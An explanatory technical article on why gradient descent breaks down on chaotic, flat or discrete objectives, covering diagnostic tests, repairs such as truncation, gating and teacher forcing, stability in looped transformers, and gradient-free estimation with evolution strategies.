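# Optimizing chaotic, discrete and non-differentiable objectives where gradient methods break down

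## What a gradient is and three ways it can fail

Gradient descent is a method for improving a system that has many adjustable numbers. Someone first chooses an objective, a single number that measures how well or badly the system does: the error of a weather forecast, the distance a simulated robot walks, the score of a language model on a test. The adjustable numbers are the parameters. In a neural network they are mostly the weights on the connections between its units, and a large network has billions of them. The gradient is the list of slopes of the objective, one for each parameter, where a slope is the rate at which the objective changes when that parameter moves slightly and the others stay put. The objective falls fastest in the direction opposite to the gradient. Gradient descent therefore moves all the parameters a small distance that way, computes the gradient again at the new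 point, and repeats:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the parameters, L is the objective, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. To maximize a reward instead of minimizing an error, we change the minus sign to a plus.

This procedure doesn't require anyone to know what a given parameter does. Gradients improve systems that nobody understands in detail, especially neural networks. The range of problems they work on therefore affects how fast AI can improve without anyone first working out why it works.

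### What the slopes cost

The obvious way to estimate a slope is to change one parameter, rerun the computation and measure how much the objective changes. Doing this for n parameters takes n + 1 runs, so one step of gradient descent on a network with a billion weights would need about a billion runs. The estimate is also inexact, because the objective's curvature distorts it when the parameter change is large and rounding error dominates it when the change is tiny.

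Backpropagation computes the slopes for all inputs in one backward pass, even if there are a million of them. It works because any numerical program is a chain of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and logarithms, each with a known derivative. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, illustrate it with the function y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. A forward pass computes and stores the intermediate values and the result: ln 2 = 0.693, the product 10, sin 5 = −0.959, and y = 11.652. The backward pass starts from y and works towards the inputs, multiplying by each operation's derivative along the way. The input x₂ affects y through the product, which contributes 2 (the stored value of x₁), and through the sine, which contributes −cos 5 = −0.284, so its slope is 1.716. The slope for x₁ is 5 + 1/2 =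 5.5.

*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) explains why the backward pass takes little computation. It crosses each link between an operation and one of its inputs exactly once, doing a small fixed amount of work each time. Each elementary operation has only a few inputs, so the number of links is at most a fixed multiple of the number of operations. If the program takes T operations, computing the objective and its entire gradient takes at most C × T operations, where C depends on the set of elementary operations and not on the number of parameters. This is called the cheap gradient principle. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits the observation to Phil Wolfe, who published it in 1982, but several groups had the idea independently. Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 work is often cited as the first published description, and David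 Rumelhart and colleagues made the method famous among neural network researchers in 1986.

In practice C is small. Baydin and colleagues put it below 6 and typically between 2 and 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a typical figure of 4 to 5. Baydin and colleagues also timed the methods on a formula for the free energy of a mixed fluid, with up to 50 variables. At 50 variables, the nudging method took 28.6 times as long as evaluating the formula once, and backpropagation took 1.96 times as long. Backpropagation's ratio barely changed between 8 and 50 variables.

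Running a program forwards gives one number, the value of the objective. Adding a backward pass gives all n partial derivatives, one for each parameter, for a few times as much computation. For a model with a billion parameters, this is far less computation than estimating each derivative separately. The saving applies only to first derivatives. The full matrix of second derivatives has n² entries and takes roughly n times as much computation as the gradient. The backward pass also needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, so the program must either store them, which takes memory, or recompute them.

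### Differentiating a repeated step

Many of the computations that people would like to improve consist of one step repeated over and over. Write s(t) for the state after t steps, the complete set of numbers that the next step needs, and f for the step itself:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), θ)

This is called an unrolled computation when it is written out as one long chain. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) and *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) point out that much of machine learning has this form.

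| Computation | State s | One step f | Parameters θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent neural network reading a text | The network's running memory | Read the next word, update the memory | The network's weights |
| Simulated robot | Positions and velocities | One tick of the physics, with the controller acting | The controller's weights |
| Training run | The weights of the model in training | One update by the training algorithm | Settings such as the learning rate |

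The last row has an inner loop that trains a model, usually by gradient descent, and an outer loop that adjusts how that training happens. For the outer loop, the whole training run is one long computation whose final state is the trained model. A metagradient is the slope of that model's performance with respect to a training setting.

To get the gradient of an unrolled computation, let J(t) be the Jacobian of step t, the matrix saying how a small change in s(t) alters s(t+1). Let B(t) be the corresponding matrix for a small change in θ at that step alone, and let D(t) be the total effect of θ on the state s(t). The chain rule gives

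D(t+1) = J(t) D(t) + B(t)

In words, the effect of θ so far passes through the next step, and θ also acts afresh on that step. If the starting state does not depend on θ, then D(0) = 0 and the first few cases are

D(1) = B(0)

D(2) = J(1) B(0) + B(1)

D(3) = J(2) J(1) B(0) + J(2) B(1) + B(2)

After T steps, D(T) is a sum of T terms. The term for step k is J(T−1) J(T−2) … J(k+1) B(k), which is the effect of θ at step k multiplied by the Jacobian of each later step. Multiplying D(T) by the slope of the objective with respect to the final state gives the gradient. If the objective includes a loss at every step, the gradient is the sum of these expressions for each step, plus any direct effect of θ on the losses. Backpropagation computes the same sum starting from the last step and working backward.

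Long products of Jacobians cause the trouble. If the state is a single number and each Jacobian is 1.1, a hundred of them multiply to about 13,800, while if each is 0.9, the product is about 0.00003. The gradient of a long computation therefore tends either to explode, so that the earliest steps dominate it, or to vanish, so that they contribute almost nothing. Recurrent networks were notorious for both problems.

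### The logistic map and chaos

A gradient can explode even when the state stays bounded. The standard example is the logistic map, which replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x). If x starts between 0 and 1, every later value also lies in that interval.

The slope of one step is 4 − 8x. Start at 0.2 and the next states are 0.64, 0.9216, 0.289 and 0.822. The slopes of those four steps are 2.4, −1.12, −3.37 and 1.69, and they multiply to 15.3. That is close to 2⁴ = 16, and not by accident. Poulin and Touchette (2008), in *On a generalization of the logistic map*, give the reason. Write x as sin²(πa), and one step of the map just doubles a and drops its whole-number part. After n steps, then,

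x(n) = sin²(2ⁿ π a)

In binary notation, doubling shifts the digits of a one place to the left, and the leading digit falls away. After 50 steps the first 50 binary digits of the start have gone, and the state depends entirely on digits that were once too small to notice. Sensitivity to the start has grown by a factor of about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵. (The exact slope is 2ⁿ times the square root of x(n)(1 − x(n)) / x(0)(1 − x(0)), a correction that depends only on the two endpoints and is usually of moderate size.)

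The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the rate of this growth. For a map of a single number, it is the long-run average of ln|slope| along a trajectory. For the logistic map it equals ln 2, about 0.693, for almost every starting point. A trajectory that starts at exactly 0 is an exception, because it stays there, where the slope is 4. When the state has many components, the leading exponent is the average rate at which the product of Jacobians grows in its fastest-growing direction. Two trajectories that start a tiny distance δ apart will typically be about δe^(λt) apart after t steps, until the gap is as wide as the region they move in.

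A positive exponent indicates chaos if the system's state stays bounded. The map from x to 2x has the same exponent, ln 2, but is not chaotic because its trajectories move apart without limit. In the logistic map, which is also deterministic, nearby trajectories separate too, but they stay bounded, so they keep folding back over one another.

Extra precision does little to keep a computed chaotic trajectory accurate. Angelidis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Trust Chaos?*, computed the logistic map with 500 decimal digits and found that the trajectory stayed within 0.01 of the true one for 1,656 steps. With 1,000 digits, it stayed that close for 3,320 steps. Each additional digit adds about 3.3 steps, so a trajectory computed with the 16 or so digits of ordinary computer arithmetic would stay that close for fewer than 50.

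For an optimizer, the rapid oscillation of the objective is a bigger problem than rounding. Suppose the objective is x(50) and the only parameter is the starting value. As the starting value moves from 0 to 1, x(50) rises to 1 and falls back to 0 about 560 trillion times. The slope is well defined at every point, but it only gives the direction up the nearest hump, which is around 10⁻¹⁵ wide. A step of 0.001 in that direction passes over hundreds of billions of humps and lands somewhere unrelated. The same happens if the parameter is the 4 in the formula instead of the starting value, because the terms of that gradient contain the same products of slopes.

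### Useless, flat and discrete

Chaos is thus a case where the slope exists but does not help. Metz and colleagues describe such gradients as formally correct but not necessarily useful to an algorithm. They plotted the objective for a simulated walking robot and for training a small network, and both curves were smooth when the computation ran for a few steps but became jagged in places as it ran for more. A jagged objective may still have a broad trend, as in their toy example, 0.1 sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1, which is a wide bowl with a ripple on it. The ripple never gets taller than 0.1 however large w becomes, so the bottom of the bowl is easy to see on a graph, but the ripple's steepest slope grows in proportion to w. Between x = −10 and x = 10, the bowl is never steeper than 0.2, and the steepest parts of the ripple exceed that once w passes 2π.

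A different failure occurs when the slope is zero almost everywhere. If a classifier labels 873 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, it will very probably still label 873 correctly after one weight changes by a millionth. The slope of accuracy is therefore zero except at the isolated points where a label flips, where accuracy jumps and has no slope. Any pass/fail score behaves like this. People therefore train classifiers on a smooth substitute, such as the probability the network assigns to the right label, and use accuracy only for reporting. Physical contact also produces flat regions. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a ball that should strike a pivoting bar and transfer momentum to it. Any throw that misses transfers no momentum, so missing by slightly less doesn't change the result.

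Differentiation software gives no warning of this. It differentiates the operations that the program executed and ignores the test that selected them. For a program that returns 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise, it reports a slope of zero on both sides of the jump at x = 0.

Kinks do little harm, unlike jumps and flat stretches. The most common building block of neural networks outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so it has a kink at zero, where no slope exists. Strictly speaking, this makes the whole network non-differentiable. But the slope on the positive side is 1, which is useful to gradient methods, and a computation almost never lands exactly on the kink. What software should return at a kink is a subtle question, but Gasnikov and colleagues note that what it does return is enough to prove that stochastic gradient descent (the version that uses random samples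 of the data) converges. Non-differentiability causes trouble when a function is flat or broken over whole regions.

In the last kind of failure, the thing to be adjusted is not a continuous number. A designer may choose between two types of layer for a network, or between 12 layers and 13, or may rewrite a line of code. One can compare the score before and after such a change, but there is no slope to compute, because a slope is defined by making the change ever smaller, and these changes can't be. This holds even if the objective is smooth in all the continuous parameters.

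These problems call for different remedies. One can handle chaos by shortening the computation, altering the system so that its Jacobians stop growing, or averaging away the ripples in the objective. The first two don't help with a flat objective, which needs either a smooth substitute or a probe wide enough to reach the next jump. For a discrete choice, one can either translate the options into continuous numbers or search by trying options and keeping the good ones. Real tasks often combine all three problems. For example, someone looking for a better network design may be choosing among layer types (discrete) and judging them by test accuracy (flat between jumps) after a training run of many thousands of steps (possibly chaotic).

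The objective may also have a useful gradient that backpropagation can't compute. This happens when the objective's value comes from a laboratory measurement or a closed-source commercial simulator, because backpropagation has no accessible sequence of operations to work back through.

### Two ways to estimate a slope

Averaging, the most common remedy, replaces the original objective with a smoothed objective, which is the original's average over random perturbations of the parameters or of the system's actions. The average of a jagged or stepped curve can be smooth and have a useful slope. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large system, so one estimates its gradient from samples in one of two ways.

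A first-order estimator differentiates through the computation at each of several perturbed points and averages the resulting gradients. A zeroth-order estimator runs the computation at the perturbed points without differentiating it, and infers a slope from which perturbations scored better. Evolution strategies, which perturb all the parameters at once, are zeroth-order estimators. When the objective is continuous and reasonably well behaved, both estimators are correct on average. The first-order estimator is usually much less noisy because each of its samples provides one number per parameter, while each zeroth-order sample provides a single number.

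On the rippled bowl, that advantage reverses. Metz and colleagues blurred the curve with random noise of standard deviation 0.3 and compared first-order and zeroth-order estimates of the same gradient. As the ripple became finer, the variance of the first-order estimate kept growing because it averages slopes, which kept getting steeper. The zeroth-order estimate uses only the curve's heights, not its derivative, so its variance stayed constant and it gave the better estimate.

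The first-order estimator fails on a step function. Suh and colleagues take the function that is 0 below zero and 1 above it, and add Gaussian noise to the input. The smoothed objective is then the probability that the noisy input is above zero, which rises as the parameter increases. With noise of standard deviation 1, its slope at the step is about 0.4. But the step function is flat at every sampled point, so every sampled slope is zero and so is their average. Their spread is also zero, so the usual check for error does not reveal the problem. The zeroth-order estimator is correct on average here, because some perturbations cross the step and change the function's value.

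Replacing the step with a very steep ramp makes the first-order estimator work again in principle, but often not in practice. Suppose a sampled slope is 1,000 with probability 1 in 1,000 and 0 otherwise. The true average is 1, but a batch of 100 samples has about a 90% chance of containing only zeros. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. It is less clear how much it matters in real tasks. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in small test problems but found that on standard robot control tasks, keeping the variance down was enough to get strong results.

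Neither estimator applies directly to the choice of a layer type, because both work by adding small random amounts to numbers. To use them, a designer must first represent the choice with numbers, such as the probability of picking each option.

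## Testing and repairing a gradient through a long computation

Gradient descent can stall on a long computation because of a coding error, chaos, a flat objective or a bad step size, and a few tests usually tell these causes apart.

### Four tests

Start by checking that the software computes the right derivative. Choose a random direction v among the parameters, move a small distance ε each way along it, and compare the change in the objective with what the gradient predicts:

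(L(θ + εv) − L(θ − εv)) / 2ε ≈ ∇L(θ) · v

This finite-difference check takes two runs regardless of the number of parameters, and both runs must use the same random numbers. It helps to try several values of ε, since very large and very small values both give poor estimates. If the code is correct and the objective is smooth, the two sides agree to several digits over a wide range of ε between those extremes.

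On a chaotic system, the finite-difference check works only for short runs. After 10 steps of the logistic map, the humps in the objective are about 0.002 wide on average, and an ε of one millionth fits inside nearly all of them. After 50 steps, the humps are so narrow that no ε works in ordinary computer arithmetic. If the same code gives gradients that agree at 10 steps but not at 50, this suggests chaos. Disagreement at 10 steps suggests a bug or a jump in the objective.

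The next step is to compute the gradient for runs of different lengths and random seeds, and plot its size and variance against the number of steps. If the vertical axis is logarithmic, a rising straight line means exponential growth. Metz and colleagues made this plot for Ant, a four-legged robot in the Brax physics simulator. The variance grew exponentially with the length of the run, even though the objective looked smooth when averaged over seeds. Collecting more samples helps little, because the error of an average falls only with the square root of the number of samples. If every step doubles the typical gradient, as in the logistic map, the variance quadruples, so each additional step requires four times as many samples for the same accuracy.

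The growth comes from the Jacobians, which one can measure directly. The eigenvalues of each Jacobian (the factors by which it stretches the directions it doesn't turn) are not enough, because successive Jacobians can pass growth from one direction to another. For example, one matrix might turn the state (a, b) into (2b, 0) and another might turn it into (0, 2a). Both have only zero eigenvalues, but alternating them quadruples one component every two steps.

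What counts is the product. Multiplying hundreds of Jacobians together soon exceeds the range of computer numbers, so Engelken (2023), in *Gradient Flossing*, uses a standard method that rescales along the way. Take a vector of length 1, multiply it by the Jacobian of the first step, write down its new length r(1), shrink it back to length 1, and go on to the next step. The average logarithm of these lengths estimates the leading Lyapunov exponent:

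λ ≈ (ln r(1) + ln r(2) + … + ln r(T)) / T

To measure the k largest Lyapunov exponents, one follows k perpendicular vectors at once and makes them perpendicular again every few steps, since otherwise they all turn toward the fastest-growing direction. For a state of N numbers, restoring perpendicularity takes time proportional to Nk² each time, so measuring all the exponents of a large system is slow.

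Whether the exponent λ is a problem depends on the length of the run. Sensitivity grows by a factor of about e^(λT) over T steps, so an exponent of 0.05 gives a harmless factor of 7 over 40 steps but a factor of nearly 500 million over 400 steps.

Metz and colleagues used Jacobian measurements to show that gradients through the same simulator can explode or not, depending on the controller's initial weights. They gave Ant a neural network controller with random initial weights, then made a second version with those weights multiplied by 0.01, keeping the physics and network architecture the same. For both versions they recorded the largest eigenvalue of each step's Jacobian, the largest eigenvalue of the accumulated product, and the size of the gradient. With the original weights, many eigenvalues exceeded 1, the product grew exponentially and the gradient exploded. With the smaller weights,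 many eigenvalues were close to 1, the product hardly grew and the gradient did not explode.

The stable version is not very useful, however, because a controller with such small weights presumably exerts almost no force on the legs. Metz and colleagues also warn that optimization tends to move a system toward unstable regions, so a good result at initialization may not last.

The remaining test is to plot slices of the objective along random directions for several run lengths, first with the random seed fixed and then averaged over many seeds. A slice shows whether there is a broad trend underneath the roughness, and so whether smoothing is worth trying. One smooth slice doesn't prove much. When Metz and colleagues studied a learned optimizer (a small network that computes the weight updates for training another network), many random directions gave flat, well-behaved curves, and they had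 to choose among ten candidates to show the instability.

A gradient can pass the finite-difference check and still be useless, because the check confirms only the slope at one point and the optimizer moves some distance from it. Low variance doesn't prove that a gradient is useful either, as the step function example showed. A useful further test is to take the proposed step at its real size, measure the objective again, and see whether it improved by roughly the predicted amount.

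### Gating, clipping and truncation

The most thorough repair is to switch to a system whose Jacobians don't grow. Language model designers can do this because they are free to use any architecture that performs well. However, someone optimizing a robot in a simulator needs the real physics, and replacing it with less chaotic dynamics will bias the result.

Recurrent networks are the classic case where a switch is possible. If each update is close to the identity, meaning that it adds only a small change to the old state, its Jacobian has eigenvalues close to 1. Le and colleagues initialized networks this way in 2015, but the weights drift during training and the gradient problems can return. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) builds a near-identity update into its architecture. It multiplies each component of its memory by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes,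 and then adds new content. A gate near 1 carries the memory forward and the gradient back almost unchanged. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) applies the same principle to a transformer that repeats its layers, using a gate biased toward leaving the state as it is.

Engelken's gradient flossing adds the squares of the leading Lyapunov exponents to the training objective, which pushes them toward zero. The method improved accuracy on synthetic tasks with long delays between cause and effect. In small networks, the leading exponent reached targets of −1, −0.5 and 0 within 100 rounds of training, but it did not seem able to reach positive targets. All repairs of this kind share a limitation, because a network with no positive exponent cannot imitate a chaotic system. A gate alone is less restrictive, so LSTMs can still become chaotic, and their gradients then explode.

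Gradient clipping leaves the system unchanged and scales any gradient longer than a threshold c down to length c, keeping its direction. This works well when gradients rarely explode, because it stops one bad batch from ruining the weights. It doesn't help when every gradient is bad, since the direction still comes from whichever product of Jacobians grew the most. Metz and colleagues tried many combinations of clipping threshold and learning rate on Ant with full 400-step gradients, and none produced a controller with positive performance.

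Truncation removes the long products by stopping backpropagation after B steps, which keeps the last B terms of the sum for D(T) and drops the others. The gradient then omits effects that take longer than B steps to appear. Metz and colleagues cut the 400 steps of Ant into windows of different lengths. With short windows, the robot typically learned to lunge a little way to the right and stay on its feet. Long windows failed just as the full gradient had, and only a narrow range in between produced walking. The resulting bias matters more in some tasks than others, and it can be severe when tuning a training run, where short windows favor settings that give early gains.

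For learned physics simulators, however, even the most drastic truncation reduces accuracy only slightly. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (List, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of training networks to predict how a physical system evolves, or to correct the errors of a coarse numerical solver. One uses full backpropagation through many steps, and the other runs the same steps forward but passes no gradient from one step to the previous one. Full backpropagation was the most accurate, but the truncated version came close across several physical systems and architectures. Most of the benefit of a long run evidently came from the forward part, which trains the network on the slightly wrong states that it will produce in use. The truncated version is useful in practice because it doesn't need a differentiable solver, and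 few existing solvers are differentiable. Its gradient drifts further from the true one as the run gets longer, so this approach also has a maximum useful length.

### Fixed points and long-run averages

In some computations only the end point matters. Suppose that repeating the step brings the state to a fixed point s*, where s* = f(s*, θ). A small change in θ moves the fixed point, and its total effect D* must satisfy the same recurrence as before, with the same D* on both sides:

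D* = J D* + B, and therefore D* = (I − J)⁻¹ B = B + JB + J²B + …

Here I is the identity matrix, and J and B are the Jacobians at the fixed point. This method, called implicit differentiation, requires no record of the path, so its memory use doesn't depend on how many steps the state took to settle. For example, repeating s → 0.5s + θ leads to s* = 2θ, and the formula gives the correct slope, 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. Truncating to one, two or three steps keeps that many terms of the series and gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75. When the Jacobian shrinks perturbations, truncation approximates implicit differentiation, with an error that falls geometrically as steps are added.

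Implicit differentiation requires the computation to converge, without randomness, to a single fixed point. A chaotic system never converges this way, so the method doesn't work for it.

Other objectives are averages over a very long run, such as the mean drag on a wing or the mean temperature in a climate model. In many chaotic systems, called ergodic, such averages hardly depend on the starting state. For example, the long-run average of the logistic map is 1/2 from almost every starting value. Gradients backpropagated through the simulation still explode, because backpropagation compares two trajectories that start at the same point and then separate. Shadowing methods instead compare the original trajectory with one that has a slightly different parameter and a start shifted slightly to keep the two close throughout. This shift is acceptable because it hardly affects the average.

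Suppose every Jacobian is 2 and every B is 1, so that D(t+1) = 2D(t) + 1. Starting from D(0) = 0, D reaches about 10¹⁵ after 50 steps. Starting from D(0) = −1, it stays at −1. Least squares shadowing, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2014, finds a similarly small solution for a whole system by minimizing the sum of the squared sizes of the D's, subject to the recurrence.

Later versions of shadowing save computation by treating only the unstable directions, and by 2021 researchers had used shadowing on turbulent flows. Metz and colleagues also listed alternatives from climate science that average the gradients of many short runs or work with the probability distribution of states instead of single trajectories. All these methods need a system that settles into steady statistical behavior and an objective that is a long-run average, so they don't apply to the distance a robot covers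 in ten seconds from a standing start or the final loss of a training run.

### Learning from chaotic data

Weather and climate modelers also use nudging, which slows the growth of gradients by adding a term to the objective that keeps the simulated state near a reference trajectory. In 2021, Metz and colleagues knew of no use of nudging in machine learning, but teacher forcing, a much older technique for recurrent networks, is similar. During training, it replaces the network's state with one inferred from the measured data, and the network continues from there.

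Forcing of this kind matters most when the aim is to reproduce a chaotic system, because the network must then be chaotic itself. In *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021) proved that if a recurrent network converges to a chaotic attractor (the bounded set of states it keeps visiting), then from almost every starting state its gradients explode as the run gets longer. The gradients stay bounded, however long the run, if the network converges to a stable fixed point or a repeating cycle. The theorem covers standard recurrent networks, LSTMs and the other common types.

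The central step of the proof is short. The leading Lyapunov exponent is the limit of

(1/T) ln ‖J(T) J(T−1) … J(2)‖

where the double bars denote the largest factor by which the product can stretch a vector. If the exponent is positive, as chaos requires, that factor must grow without limit, at a rate of about e^(λT). The gradient contains the same products, and the rest of the proof shows that the terms do not cancel. So an architecture that guarantees bounded gradients for arbitrarily long runs also excludes chaos, and would fit chaotic data badly. Mikhaeil and colleagues concluded that the repair has to come from the training procedure.

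They proposed forcing the network only once every predictability time, ln 2/λ, which is how long a small error takes to double. For brain recordings with an exponent of 0.017 per step, that is 41 steps. On two textbook chaotic systems and a temperature record from Jena in Germany, the best interval agreed well with this formula. Clipping alone gave much worse results, even with LSTMs. Cutting the run into windows of the best length also failed if each window started from zero or from the network's own last state instead of from the data. The benefit therefore came from returning to the data rather than from truncation alone.

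Forcing at intervals still lets gradients grow between one reset and the next. Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, removed that growth by forcing a little at every step. Before each step they replace the network's state z with a blend of z and the data-inferred state z̄:

(1 − α) z + α z̄

The next state now depends on only a fraction 1 − α of the present one, so every Jacobian is multiplied by 1 − α, and a product of n Jacobians by (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0 the network runs freely, and with α = 1 no gradient passes from step to step. Setting α = 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the largest factor by which any of the Jacobians can stretch a vector, guarantees that the products never explode. In the logistic map, the steepest slope is 4, so α = 0.75 would be safe. The average growth is only a factor of 2 per step, which α = 0.5 would cancel.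 Hess and colleagues found the safe value too cautious in practice. They start training at α = 1 and lower it gradually, using an estimate of the average growth to set the minimum.

On a 64-channel brain recording, the long-run behavior of Hess and colleagues' network matched the data much better than the alternatives did. By one measure, the mismatch between the real and generated attractors was 2.1, compared with 14 for the same network trained with occasional forcing and 30 for an LSTM trained with truncated backpropagation. Its 20-step forecasts were worse, though, with an error of 0.55 against 0.25 for occasional forcing. Hess and colleagues also did not get similar gains when they applied the method to a related architecture.

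Forcing requires measured data and a way to translate the data into network states, so it suits forecasting and scientific modeling. A robot learning to walk has no recorded trajectory to follow unless someone supplies a demonstration.

### Looped language models

Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each have their own weights. A looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer runs one shared block of layers several times before it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), which adds computation without adding weights. Ordinary layers usually come before and after the block. The repeated runs form an unrolled computation whose state is the set of vectors the model holds for the text. This computation is short, with between two and a few dozen steps, but it can still be unstable.

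Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, made the approach prominent in 2025. Geiping and colleagues called it a proof of concept in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025). According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), they trained it on 800 billion tokens, and it improved on reasoning tests with up to 50 loops. The number of loops varied randomly during training, and backpropagation went through only the last 8. *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first large run stalled when the internal vectors became the same for every token. The final design rescales the vectors before and after each part of a layer. Ouro, another family of looped models from 2025, started with eight loops, but its developers cut this to four after the loss spiked.

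Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, traced one kind of instability to a specific part of the loop. They wrote the update as

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + R(h(t), e)

where h is the state, e is the input text after the first layers, A and B are matrices (B here is a learned weight matrix), and R contains everything nonlinear. Without R, the state explodes if the spectral radius of A, the size of its largest eigenvalue, exceeds 1. Earlier designs either fixed it at exactly 1 or left it free. In experiments with a free A, the runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, and the runs that converged had kept it below 1. Parcae makes A diagonal and computes each entry as the exponential of a negative number, so it always lies between 0 and 1 whatever the training does. An unmodified looped model converged only at the lowest of five learning rates, a version with extra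 rescaling converged at the lowest two, and Parcae converged at all five. The constraint covers only the linear part, and R could still amplify the state. Loss spikes late in training did persist until Prairie and colleagues also normalized the input e.

Marchenko and colleagues trained a four-loop model with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch. Like Ouro, it has an exit gate, which assigns a probability to stopping after each loop. Early in training, the gate can learn to always stop after the first loop. The later loops then receive no gradient, and the model continues training as an ordinary transformer. The training loss looked the same whether or not this had happened, so the problem was visible only in the gate's probabilities. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start and adding a stronger penalty for concentrating on one exit solved the problem. The finished model scored 83%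 on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, against 69% for an unlooped model of the same size trained on the same data, but training it took about four times as much computation per token.

| Model | Loops in training | Loops in backpropagation | What keeps it stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | Random number | Last 8 | Rescaling before and after each part of a layer |
| Ouro (2025) | 8, later 4 | Apparently all | Fewer loops, weaker gate penalty after the first stage |
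| Parcae (2026) | Random, averaging 8 in the released models | Half the average number | Entries of A below 1, normalized input |
| Model of Marchenko and colleagues (2026) | 4 | All 4 | Gradual start, gradient clipping at length 1.0, stronger gate penalty |

Some small models for reasoning puzzles are trained by backpropagating through only the last step. In *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?*, Merin (2026) measured the size of the missing part of the gradient, relative to the whole, when backpropagation covers only a window of the final loops. Huginn, run for 32 loops, loses 36% with a window of 8. The smallest Parcae model, run for 16 loops, loses 18% with the same window. In both, the gradient signal shrinks by 12 to 20% per loop on the way back, so loops far from the output contribute little. In Ouro, the signal grows by an average factor of 1.88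 per loop, and a window of two out of four loops would lose 81%. This growth is manageable over four loops but would be less so over many more.

The share of the gradient that truncation removes is a poor predictor of how much the loss rises. With only one of 32 loops in the window, a Parcae model loses about 82% of its gradient. Yet in a short fine-tuning run, that window raised the loss by only about 0.04, while not training the loop at all raised it by 0.18. Merin could not show that measuring the missing share predicts the effect of truncation any better than simple rules based on the window length.

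*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that truncation can even be desirable. Its looped models tend toward fixed points, where backpropagating through only the last few loops approximates implicit differentiation. Using implicit differentiation itself from the start destabilized training, because a new model has no fixed point yet. Truncated backpropagation doesn't need a fixed point, because from any state it gives the exact gradient of the last few loops with the earlier state held constant. Huang and colleagues trained models with five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by more than 25% in models trained with full backpropagation and by at most 2% in models trained with backpropagation through the last two loops.

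Truncation also saves computation. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) found a saving of roughly 30% per token in their setup. Using that saving to train on more data lowered the loss, although each loop became less valuable. In *Truncate or Not?*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the number of loops and the window separately across nearly 600 training runs. If a model must have eight loops, the best window under their fitted formula is two, with a predicted saving of 34% over full backpropagation at the same loss. If the number of loops can be chosen, fewer loops with full backpropagation are better. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so eight loops with a window of two use as much as four loops with full backpropagation. The four-loop version had the lower loss at all five model sizes, by 0.028 at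 the smallest and 0.009 at the largest.

By the same formula, an unlooped model makes the best use of training computation if memory is not a constraint. The best looped design has two loops, both in the window. It slightly beat the best unlooped model in a direct comparison, with 27% fewer parameters (not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back) but 8% more training computation.

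## Estimating a slope without derivatives

When a computation has no gradient, or has one that can't be repaired, one can still run it with slightly different parameters and use the scores to work out which changes helped. This estimates the gradient of the smoothed objective.

### From scores to a slope

Let d be the number of parameters, and let u be a list of d independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With noise of size σ, the smoothed objective is

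L_σ(θ) = average over u of L(θ + σu)

Take a single parameter first, and write the average as an integral over the point y = θ + σu where the perturbed parameter lands:

L_σ(θ) = ∫ L(y) p(y − θ) dy

Here p is the bell curve with standard deviation σ, which is proportional to exp(−(y − θ)²/2σ²). The parameter θ now appears only in the bell curve. Moving θ changes how much weight each height L(y) gets in the average, but it leaves the heights alone, so we never have to differentiate L. The slope of the bell curve with respect to θ is the curve itself times (y − θ)/σ². Since y − θ = σu, that factor is u/σ. The same argument works for every parameter, which gives

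∇L_σ(θ) = average over u of L(θ + σu) u/σ

*Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) derives the formula this way. Evolution strategies (ES) estimate the right-hand side by drawing n random lists u, running the computation once for each, and averaging the n results.

For example, let L be θ², whose slope at θ = 3 is 6, and let σ be 0.1. If u = 1, the score is 3.1² = 9.61 and the estimate is 96.1. If u = −1, the score is 2.9² = 8.41 and the estimate is −84.1. The two estimates average to exactly 6, but each is far off because the height of the curve, which is unrelated to the slope, adds about 90 to the first and subtracts about 90 from the second.

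Subtracting a baseline removes most of this noise. Because u averages to zero, we can subtract any fixed number from every score without changing the average estimate. With L(3) = 9 as the baseline, the two estimates become 6.1 and 5.9. Nesterov points out that the estimate grows without limit as σ shrinks if there is no baseline, but stays bounded with one.

Paired sampling, or antithetic sampling, runs the computation at both θ + σu and θ − σu and uses

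(L(θ + σu) − L(θ − σu)) u / 2σ

The subtraction cancels the height and the curvature, which affects both sides equally. In the example, the pair gives exactly 6. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) used pairs and replaced the scores with their ranks, so that one extreme score could not dominate an update.

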